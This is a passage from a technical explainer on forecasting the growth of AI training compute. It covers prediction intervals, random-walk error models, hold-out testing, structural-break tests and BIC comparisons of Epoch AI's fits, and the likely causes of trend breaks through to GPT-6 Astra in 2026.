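A confidence interval for the slope gives a likely range for the growth rate, while a prediction interval gives the range where a future model will probably fall, and individual models often fall far from the line. Epoch AI's growth rate for notable models has a narrow confidence interval, 3.7× to 4.6×, because it rests on 333 compute estimates. When Epoch AI tested the fit on models left out of it, the average squared error was 3.27. If that is in base-10 logarithms, as the spread of the data suggests, a typical model missed the line by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. Adding more models would narrow the confidence interval further but would not reduce this scatter.

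Extending the line through the five example models to July 2025 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The match is luck, since the regression's 90% prediction interval for that date runs from about 7 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is itself uncertain by a factor of 31 either way.

Even a regression's prediction interval may be too narrow, because the method assumes that departures from the line are independent. Under that assumption, if this year's model falls below the line, next year's is no more likely to do so. But setbacks can last. For example, if a data centre opens a year late, the developer's later training runs may also fall below the line.

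### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which setbacks and leaps are permanent. They apply it to the costs of technologies, but the mathematics is the same for compute. Let y be the logarithm of the quantity. Each year, y changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of K:

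next year's y = this year's y + μ + shock

To predict t years ahead, a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and multiplies it by t. This forecast has two sources of error.

Future shocks are unpredictable, and they accumulate. Each shock has variance K², so the sum of t independent shocks has variance tK².

The estimate of the drift is also off, because past shocks affected it. An average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this error by t, which multiplies its variance by t², giving t²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

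variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

When the forecast horizon t is shorter than the record length m, future shocks contribute most of the variance, so more history would help only a little. If the record were infinitely long, we would know the drift exactly, but the variance would still be tK².

The formula also accounts for the starting-point problem. Adding up the yearly changes cancels every value between the first and the last, so the estimated drift is the total change divided by m. An unusual first or last value therefore shifts the estimate, and the t²/m term measures the likely size of the resulting error.

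Finally, the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. For m = 15, a 95% interval extends 2.14 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical cost data for technologies as different as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each possible year, they fitted the model to only the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

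The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks were positively correlated, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so they cancelled less than independent shocks would. With a correlation parameter of 0.63, the model matched both the growth of the errors and their distribution, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen that value to fit the errors. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 0.25.

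Farmer and Lafond didn't model trend breaks, but several of the technologies they studied went through one, so the measured forecast errors include the effect. There was some evidence that progress fell short of the forecasts at horizons beyond 11 years.

The test was easier than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to remove using the complete series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

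Applying the results to training compute is a further stretch, because Farmer and Lafond studied costs and compute is a quantity. In an appendix on solar capacity, they say production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Training compute depends on how much companies choose to spend as well as on chip prices, so it may behave more like production.

A forecaster can replace calendar time with a variable that may be more informative. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from time alone. In the vast majority of cases, the errors had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

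### A projection five years ahead

Suppose a forecaster starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and applies Epoch AI's current growth rate of 5× a year. Compute would grow 3,125-fold in five years, reaching about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in July 2030. The width of the interval around that estimate depends on which sources of uncertainty the forecaster includes.

| Sources of uncertainty | Interval | Training compute in July 2030 (FLOP) |
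|---|---|---|
| Slope only, 4× to 6× a year | 90% | 5 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Slope, plus temporary scatter of 0.3 OOM | 95% | 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 × 10³¹ |
| Random walk, independent yearly shocks of 0.3 OOM | 95% | 3 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10³¹ |
| Random walk, shocks of 0.3 OOM with a correlation parameter of 0.63 | 95% | 1 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

The calculation for independent shocks assumes K = 0.3 orders of magnitude and m = 15 past changes. The bracket in the formula is 5 + 25/15 = 6.67, and its square root is 2.58. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a standard deviation of 0.77 orders of magnitude, and multiplying that by 2.14 gives an interval of plus or minus 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 46 in each direction. This interval is wider than the slope-only one partly because it uses a higher confidence level, but at 90% the random walk still gives plus or minus 1.4 orders of magnitude.

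With independent shocks, the 95% interval corresponds to growth of between 2.3× and 10.7× a year, sustained for five years. The model does not account for chips, electricity or money, so the interval may include rates that companies could not afford.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result is directly proportional to it. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-moving technologies also had larger shocks. For something growing 5× a year, their curved fit would give shocks of 0.31 orders of magnitude, while their straight-line fit would give 0.54. Both figures extrapolate well beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3× a year.

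The compute record itself suggests a higher value. In Epoch AI's table, the largest training run to date grew 5.3× a year on average between the end of 2012 and the end of 2021, but growth was very uneven. The record rose more than 100-fold in 2014 and did not change in 2017. The standard deviation of the yearly steps was 0.67 orders of magnitude, which would widen the interval for independent shocks to plus or minus 3.7.

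The random walk is probably too pessimistic. Some of the scatter comes from estimation errors and from whether a large model happened to come out in December or January, and neither accumulates over time. The random walk treats all scatter as permanent, while the regression treats it all as temporary, so a reasonable interval for training compute probably lies between theirs. Either way, a forecaster who quotes only the 4× to 6× range leaves out most of the uncertainty.

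### Testing a projection on data it has not seen

A hold-out test fits the trend to all but the most recent data, then compares the projection with the data left out. Epoch AI's projections of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3 are not hold-out tests, because the growth rates of 4× to 5× a year came from data that included both models. Growth from GPT-3 at those rates gives 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

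Epoch AI repeated the exercise with rates from models released before GPT-3, which makes it a hold-out test. The rate was 3.2× a year for all notable models since 2010 and 6.9× for the top 10.

| | At 3.2× a year | At 6.9× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI calls the projection reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and both models fall between the two columns. But a forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose one of the two growth rates, and neither rate's 90% interval contained the actual growth. The intervals were 2.7× to 3.8× a year for notable models and 5.9× to 8.0× for the top 10, while actual growth from GPT-3 was about 4.5× a year to GPT-4 and 4.3× to Gemini Ultra. A random-walk interval with shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude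 and ten years of history would have contained both models with either rate.

Two models released nine months apart are a small test, and they aren't independent, since both came from the same surge in investment. Farmer and Lafond's procedure is stronger because it repeats the forecast from every possible starting year and counts how often the outcome falls inside the interval. A hold-out test should also use the dataset a forecaster would have chosen at the time. Epoch AI used a database it had assembled by 2024, whereas a forecaster in June 2020 would probably have used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, which overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of 14.

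Cross-validation, which Epoch AI used to compare the shapes of its trends, can't replace a test that holds out the latest years. Epoch AI split the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. If the split was random, as is usual, the prediction for a model from 2020 can draw on models from 2023, so the test measures how well a line fills gaps in the data but shows little about how well it predicts later years.

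## Testing whether a trend has broken

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes a constant growth rate. When recent models lie well above or below the line, the rate may have changed, or a few unusual models may only make it look that way. Statistical tests can help a forecaster decide which, but they easily mislead when the forecaster chose the date to test by picking the most suspicious one on the chart.

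### Outliers, jumps, changes of slope and hyperbolic growth

In these equations, a, b and t mean the same as in the regression line, y is the logarithm of training compute, and T is the date of the break.

| Departure | Equation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | y = a + bt + d for one model only | Later models return to the line |
| Jump | y = a + bt before T, and a + bt + d after it | The old growth rate continues from a new level |
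| Change of slope | y = a + bt before T, and a + bT + c(t − T) after it | Compute grows by c OOM a year instead of b |
| Hyperbolic growth | y = a − k × log₁₀(S − t) | The growth rate keeps rising |

A jump of one order of magnitude makes every later projection ten times larger. Raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year makes a projection 1.6 times larger after one year, ten times larger after five, and a hundred times larger after ten.

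In the hyperbolic equation, S is the date at which the formula gives infinite compute, so the curve has to fail before then. When k is 1, each doubling takes half the time left until S. Starting sixteen years before S, the next three doublings take eight, four and two years.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a detector for this kind of acceleration. The detector looks for a positive third derivative, but ordinary exponential growth has one too, so the sign alone can't show that doubling times are shrinking. In simulations, it caught 85% to 95% of true accelerations and raised false alarms on 5% to 15% of the other series, depending on the noise. If one series in ten accelerated, about 61% of the alarms at the noisiest setting would be false.

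### Searching for the date

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review the standard way to date a break, which is least squares again:

1. Pick a candidate date and fit the line with a break there.
2. Add up the squared distances between the models and the fitted line.
3. Repeat for every permitted date.
4. Choose the date with the smallest total.

The search needs a minimum segment size, because a line with its own height and slope fits any two points perfectly. In the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends ruling out break dates in the first and last 15% of the sample. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of the break in its 2024 study. In a series that gains six models a year, a ten-model minimum rules out any break in the last 20 months, which is the period a forecaster cares about most.

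A series can also have several breaks. With 100 models there are fewer than 5,000 possible pairs of break dates, so a computer can try them all. Searching for one break at a time is quicker, but Casini and Perron cite a proof that this can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend, as they are here.

An estimated break date needs a confidence interval. Hansen dates a possible break in American GDP growth to the end of 1980, using data from 1960 to 2011. One method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another gives mid-1981 to mid-2011, which covers most of the later data but excludes the estimate. According to Casini and Perron, when the break is small, intervals from the first method contain the true date less often than they should. They say the second method is more reliable but can produce intervals as long as the whole sample.

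### Why an ordinary significance test misleads

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow proposed the classic test for a break, which checks whether two periods differ by more than chance would explain. It assumes that the analyst chose the dividing date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries fifty dates and tests the one with the largest difference is more likely to mistake chance variation for a break.

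To correct for searching over break dates, analysts compare the largest test statistic with the largest one that chance would produce over the same search. When a single coefficient may change, the 1% threshold is 6.6 for an ordinary test, but Hansen's notes give 12.2 for a searched date.

In the GDP example, seven coefficients could change and the largest statistic was 27. An ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.0003, and correcting for the search raises it to 0.008. Hansen then simulated data with no break, ran the full search on each simulated series, and counted how often the largest statistic was at least 27. This gave a p-value of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

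Simulation suits compute data better than published thresholds, which assume that the average of the explanatory variable stays constant, whereas calendar dates keep rising. A forecaster can keep the real release dates, draw artificial compute values around a single straight line, and find the best break in each artificial dataset. The forecaster then counts how often that break improves the fit at least as much as the best break in the real data does.

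The artificial data must have the same kind of random variation as the real data, because a random walk with drift can wander away from a straight line for years even if its underlying growth rate never changes. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish such series from broken trends among the field's three main innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

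### Epoch AI's comparison of four curves

Epoch AI fitted four curves to its data from 2010 to May 2024: a straight line, a change of slope, a jump that also allows the slope to change, and a hyperbola. It compared them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs how well a curve fits against how many numbers the analyst had to estimate. For scatter that follows a normal distribution, up to a constant,

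BIC = n × ln(SSR ÷ n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of models, SSR is the sum of squared distances from the curve, and k is the number of estimated parameters. A lower score is better. Only differences in score between curves fitted to the same models are meaningful, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Models | Straight line | Change of slope | Jump | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
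| All notable models | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| Top 10 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 |

Lohn (2023) gives a rough scale for these differences in *Scaling AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence, and 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

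For notable models, the straight line has the lowest score. An ordinary significance test would have favored a change of slope, for which Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.011. The score adds a penalty of ln n for each extra parameter, which is 5.8 points with 333 models. The change of slope adds three parameters, so its penalty is 17.4 points. The reported p-value corresponds to an improvement in fit of 11.2 points, which leaves the straight line ahead by the 6.2 points shown in the table.

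That result is less decisive than it looks. A new slope and a break date account for only two of the three parameters, and the third may let the amount of scatter differ before and after the break. If two parameters had achieved the same fit, the straight line's advantage would have been only 0.4 points.

Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled datasets, and the change of slope beat the straight line in 42% of them. The 90% interval for the date of the change ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is nearly the whole period. The interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9× to about 107,000× a year, because some resamples had a break so late that a handful of models determined the new slope. Cross-validation gave almost identical errors for all four curves. Epoch AI concluded it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

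For the top 10 models, the evidence for a break is much stronger. Both curves with a break beat the straight line in every resample, and the result held for every top N from 5 to 20. These selections share most of their models, so they aren't sixteen separate confirmations. The resampling result also doesn't make a break certain, since it only shows that the finding doesn't depend on a few particular models.

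BIC also counts every model as independent evidence, although one company's successive models share budgets and data centres. With AlphaGo excluded, BIC favours the change of slope by 20.9 points. If the models carried only as much information as half as many independent ones, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, which is still strong evidence on Lohn's scale.

Lohn had found a similar break, with a BIC difference of 32, among models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. He also pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had doubled, from about 250 to 500 to 1,000 days, and suggested that diminishing returns were already discouraging larger runs. Growth had indeed been faster in the early 2010s, but the break didn't mean that growth would keep slowing. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown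 5× a year since 2020.

A better BIC doesn't always mean better predictions. With AlphaGo excluded, adding the change of slope reduced the cross-validation error for the top 10 only from 0.53 to 0.51, and adding the jump raised it to 0.54. For Google DeepMind's models, adding the jump improved BIC by 34 points but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50, so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

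### How two AlphaGo models move the break

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were far above the trend in 2017. A pair of high points in the middle of a series makes growth look faster before them and slower after them, which is exactly the pattern of a slowdown. Leaving them out changes the estimated break in the top 10:

| AlphaGo models | Curve | Date of break (90% interval) | Growth a year afterwards |
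|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Change of slope | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3× |
| Included | Jump | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4× |
| Excluded | Change of slope | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2× |
| Excluded | Jump | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8× |

There is still some break when the AlphaGo models are excluded, but its form is unclear. With those models included, a jump has a better BIC than a change of slope by 6.3 points. Without them, the change of slope has the better BIC by 1.7 points, which is an insignificant difference. Over five years, the lowest of the four growth rates gives about 410-fold growth, and the highest gives about 2,600-fold.

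Epoch AI prefers to exclude the two models and summarises growth since 2018 as about 4× a year. The models' heavy use of simulated games is a better reason to exclude them than a poor fit to the trend would be. But that reason is less convincing for recent data, because language models now also generate their own attempts during reinforcement learning. If the lower of the two estimates for AlphaGo Zero is right, that model was also less of an outlier than it seemed.

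The effect can be even larger among record-setting models, because AlphaGo Zero keeps later models from setting records. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 7.5 months for record setters after 2016 without the two AlphaGo models. With them, it was 8.5 months according to their table and a year according to their text.

### Three eras, partly drawn by eye

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, doubling about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010, in what they call the Deep Learning Era, it grew by 0.6 OOM a year. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began to train a separate group of "large-scale" models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute in this group grew by about 0.4 OOM a year.

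The slope changed around 2010 without a visible jump. Sevilla and colleagues chose that date from the history of the field instead of searching for the best fit. By 2010, researchers were commonly training large models on graphics chips, and deep networks were already competitive on several tasks. Starting the later period in 2012, the year of the image-recognition model AlexNet, changes the doubling time only from 5.6 months to 5.7. The earlier slope is less certain because it is estimated from 19 models spread over nearly six decades.

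The break in 2015 depends much more on judgment. Sevilla and colleagues classed a model as large-scale if its log compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. They chose this threshold to match their intuition about which models were large-scale, and named 13 models, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go on either side. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

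This stability doesn't establish that the group is real. If all the models came from a single normal distribution, about 22% would be more than 0.76 standard deviations above average, which is close to the large-scale group's 24% share of models from 2016 onwards. Sevilla and colleagues were also reassured that the remaining models continued at their old growth rate. But removing the models furthest above the old line would tend to leave the others close to it even if there were no separate group.

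They considered the alternative of a single trend, with compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months afterwards. They favoured two trends because the single trend had failed to predict developments after 2017, and because the largest projects had far bigger budgets. Outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero's cost at $35 million and GPT-3's at $4.6 million. They acknowledged that without inside knowledge it was hard to tell whether such projects were a new category or the upper end of an existing trend, and that the slower growth among large-scale models might be noise.

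Epoch AI dropped the 0.76 rule in 2024 and now defines frontier models by their rank. On the same data, the old rule would have given growth of 3.7× a year since 2010, compared with 5.3× under the new definition.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A hundredfold jump sounds equally dramatic in any field, but it brings the future forward by less where growth is already fast. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore measures jumps in years:

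jump in years = (progress since the last point ÷ previous progress a year) − years since the last point

Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was growing by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention raised it to 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

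For exponential growth, the same calculation works in orders of magnitude (OOM). A jump of 2 OOM equals 3.3 years of progress at 0.6 OOM a year, but 10 years at 0.2. The first large-scale models were 2 to 3 OOM above the trend for other models, which was rising by 0.6 OOM a year. That puts them 3.3 to 5 years ahead of the trend, too little to count as substantial. At the same rate, GPT-4's eightfold increase over PaLM equals 1.5 years of progress. It took 0.9 years, so the jump was about seven months.

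The result depends heavily on the previous rate, which the AI Impacts researchers chose partly by judgment. They averaged progress between the first and last points of a suitable stretch of the data, treated ambiguous curves as exponential, and generally didn't recognise a faster trend until its third point. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. They also searched for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so their collection can't show how common jumps are.

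### How long a new slope must last

Suppose a change of slope happened D years ago. The standard error of the new slope, or the typical size of its error, is approximately

standard error = s × √12 ÷ (√r × D^1.5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line, and r is the number of models a year, assuming they are spread evenly over the D years. For Epoch AI's top 10, s is about 0.7 OOM, assuming the published errors use base-10 logarithms, and r is about 6, judging by the sample sizes inferred from the BIC scores. The standard error is then very close to 1 ÷ D^1.5 OOM a year.

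If the old growth rate was 5× a year and a forecaster requires a difference of two standard errors, these are the smallest changes that would stand out:

| Years since the break | Standard error (OOM a year) | Slowdown to | Speed-up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | shrinking compute | 480× a year |
| 2 | 0.35 | no growth | 25× a year |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2.1× a year | 12× a year |
| 4 | 0.12 | 2.8× a year | 8.8× a year |
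| 5 | 0.09 | 3.3× a year | 7.5× a year |

After two years, even a complete halt in growth would barely stand out from noise. The waits are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knew the date of the break in advance and the old slope exactly, and that the scatter was independent. The test would also detect a change of exactly the listed size only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes about 25% longer.

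Ruling out a jump forces the new line to start where the old one ended, which halves the standard error. A slowdown to 2.8× can then be detected after two and a half years instead of four. Halving the scatter in the data shortens the wait by 37%, compared with 21% for doubling the number of models.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to forecast after a recent break. Hansen recommends fitting the new trend only to data from after the break, but admits there is no good theory of how to forecast then. Two years after a break, the 90% interval around a new slope of 5× a year would run from about 1.3× to 19×. Hansen also cites work showing that the best estimate includes some data from before the break, which adds a little bias but removes a lot of noise. For a series as scattered as training compute, including some earlier data seems better until several years have passed since the break.

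### Signs of a false break

- The break disappears, or its date moves by years, when one or two models are left out.
- The comparison starts or ends at an outlier, as in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, which measured the slowdown from AlphaGo Zero.
- One side of the break is a short surge, as in Epoch AI's chip sales figures, where the rush of 2023 makes later growth look like a sharp slowdown.
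- The best date lies at the edge of the permitted range, or many dates fit almost equally well.
- The new growth rate is absurd, or a change of slope and a jump disagree about whether growth sped up or slowed down.
- BIC improves but predictions of left-out models don't.
- The way the dataset was compiled changed at about the same time. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, chose models from 2020 onwards more subjectively than earlier ones.

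## What causes breaks in the trend

A statistical test can date a break and measure its size, but a forecaster projecting past it also needs to know its cause. A one-off saving, a temporary shortage and a permanent limit can all produce the same break, but growth afterwards would differ in each case.

### A procedure for attributing a break

1. Rule out changes of definition or sample. Refit the trend with another selection rule or another team's data, and check that "training compute" covers the same things before and after the break.
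2. Find the component that changed. A larger run needs more chips, faster chips, more time or a bigger share of the company's capacity, and the cause has to act on whichever of these moved. A one-off gain shifts the level of the line, while a change of slope needs something that keeps acting year after year.
3. Look for a dated event, and compare its date with the whole interval for the break instead of the single best estimate.
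4. Ask what else the cause predicts, preferably in data that didn't suggest the explanation in the first place.

The last step matters most, because almost every year in AI contains some event that looks important later.

### The speed-up around 2010

This break also appears among record-setting models alone. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for these models doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. Obscure old papers are harder to find than obscure new ones, so the researchers expect that a fuller dataset would slightly lengthen the earlier doubling time, which would make the break larger.

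Before 2010, compute grew about 1.5× a year, roughly as fast as chips improved, so researchers can't have been scaling up their projects much. Afterwards it grew about 4.3× a year. If chips kept improving at the old rate, the remaining factor of 2.9 a year came from using more of them, running them for longer or using them better.

The switch to graphics chips (GPUs), the usual explanation, does not explain the faster trend well on its own. If the switch made training ten times faster, that would account for a little over two years of the extra growth, but the faster trend lasted at least a decade. The timing also fits poorly, because researchers had described the use of GPUs for large models by 2005 and trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006.

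The trend seems to have changed around 2010 because researchers came to believe that larger networks would be worth the expense. Sevilla and colleagues point to speech recognition, where the leading laboratories became convinced of deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet made it famous. A general change of mind should also affect many fields at once, and from 2009 to 2022 compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision, every 4.8 months in language and every 6.8 months in a mixed group of other fields. Those figures are evidence against a cause specific to image recognition, but they don't rule out cheap GPUs, which would also have helped every field.

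### The slowdown around 2018 and the compute overhang

Epoch AI tentatively explains why the largest models grew more slowly after about 2018. In the early 2010s, experiments used far less computing power than was available (a "compute overhang"). Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could quickly increase the size of their training runs on small but growing clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get.

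How long an overhang lasts depends on three numbers. If the largest run uses a share *f* of the compute available for it, runs grow by a factor *g* a year and available compute grows by a factor *h*, then

years until the overhang is gone = log(1 ÷ f) ÷ (log g − log h)

For example, if training runs start at 1% of the available compute and grow 10× a year while availability doubles, the overhang lasts 2.9 years. After that, runs can only double each year unless somebody builds capacity faster. If this explanation is right, the slope of the trend should therefore fall without a drop in level.

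Sevilla and colleagues had listed other candidates for slow growth among large models:

- The chip shortage of 2020–22 pushed GPU prices in Germany and Austria to as much as three times the list price. It may have held back later runs, but it can't have started the slowdown, since Epoch AI's interval for the change of slope ends in August 2019 when the two AlphaGo outliers are left out.
- A fixed cap on budgets would have stopped growth almost completely, and growth continued at about 4× a year. Budgets that merely grew more slowly would fit.
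- Engineering became harder, because developers had to split large models across many chips. Mistakes also became expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and it couldn't afford to train the model again.
- Companies may have kept some of their largest models secret. This would be a flaw in the sample, and public data can't rule it out.

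The engineering explanation is hard to separate from the overhang, because both start to matter when a training run becomes too large for a small cluster. Epoch AI devised its account after seeing the break and says it isn't confident in it. The best available check comes from language models, which began scaling up later.

### Language models catching up around 2020

Compute for the ten largest language models grew much faster than the overall frontier after 2017, then its growth slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020 (Epoch AI's interval for the date is April 2019 to December 2021). Language models had by then caught up with the largest systems in other fields, which is enough to explain the slowdown because they now faced the same limits on hardware and money.

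The climb plausibly began around June 2017, when Google published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. An earlier study by Sevilla's group, which counted parameters instead of compute, found that the doubling time for language models fell from 18–24 months to 4–8 months sometime between 2016 and 2018.

If an overhang had run out near 10²² FLOP at the start of 2018, and the limit on training compute had then risen at the frontier's later rate of 4.2× a year, the limit would have reached about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by May 2020, which matches GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 is one of the models used to estimate the 4.2× rate, and 10²² is a round number, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, growth in training compute slowed for a second group of models at about the level the explanation implies.

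The slowdown was specific to language models. Anyone who extended the pre-2020 language trend would have projected language models far past the largest systems of any kind, which should have been a warning. Language models are now the frontier, so they have no larger systems to catch up with.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

From 2024, the most capable models were often not those trained with the most compute. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept producing leading models with smaller training runs. The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

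OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so comparisons rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less. That decrease is in the compute for the model's own training run, not in OpenAI's total research compute. Projections reported by The Information had OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

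The balance between pre-training and post-training changed. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods of training models to reason made post-training worth scaling up, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

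OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. But a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on practice tasks, and the methods still needed many experiments and specially prepared data. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model in the time it had.

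*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives a shortage of chips as another cause. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. The article relies heavily on Josh You and Epoch AI's analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

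Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. Had their compute grown 5× a year, they would have used 56 times as much as GPT-4, at least 19 times what they did use. By a rough calculation, a tenfold saving would explain most of that gap, leaving a factor of about two for scarce chips and everything else. However, the 5× rate describes the largest models, and the best models might not have grown that fast even without reasoning training.

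### Why Epoch AI expected a return to larger runs

The saving depended on post-training using a small share of total compute. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. When the two are equal, tripling it doubles the total. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year. After that, better models would again need larger training runs, and OpenAI was already adding the chips for them. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

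It also listed what could prove it wrong, including shortages of good pre-training data and of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. You's forecast was more cautious about timing, with no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

Hardware soon stopped being an obstacle, at least at the largest site. Lee (2025) combined Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 with its data on data centres in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty such runs a month use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, the site could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in two and a half months.

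### What happened in 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this was its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a research vice-president as saying the company had used that many GPUs for pre-training for the first time. If so, Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was right, and the growth in compute wasn't confined to post-training.

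OpenAI's largest model, GPT-6 Astra, is now also the most capable model on one measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. Without a compute figure for Fable, nobody outside the companies can say whether the largest model in the field is also the best.

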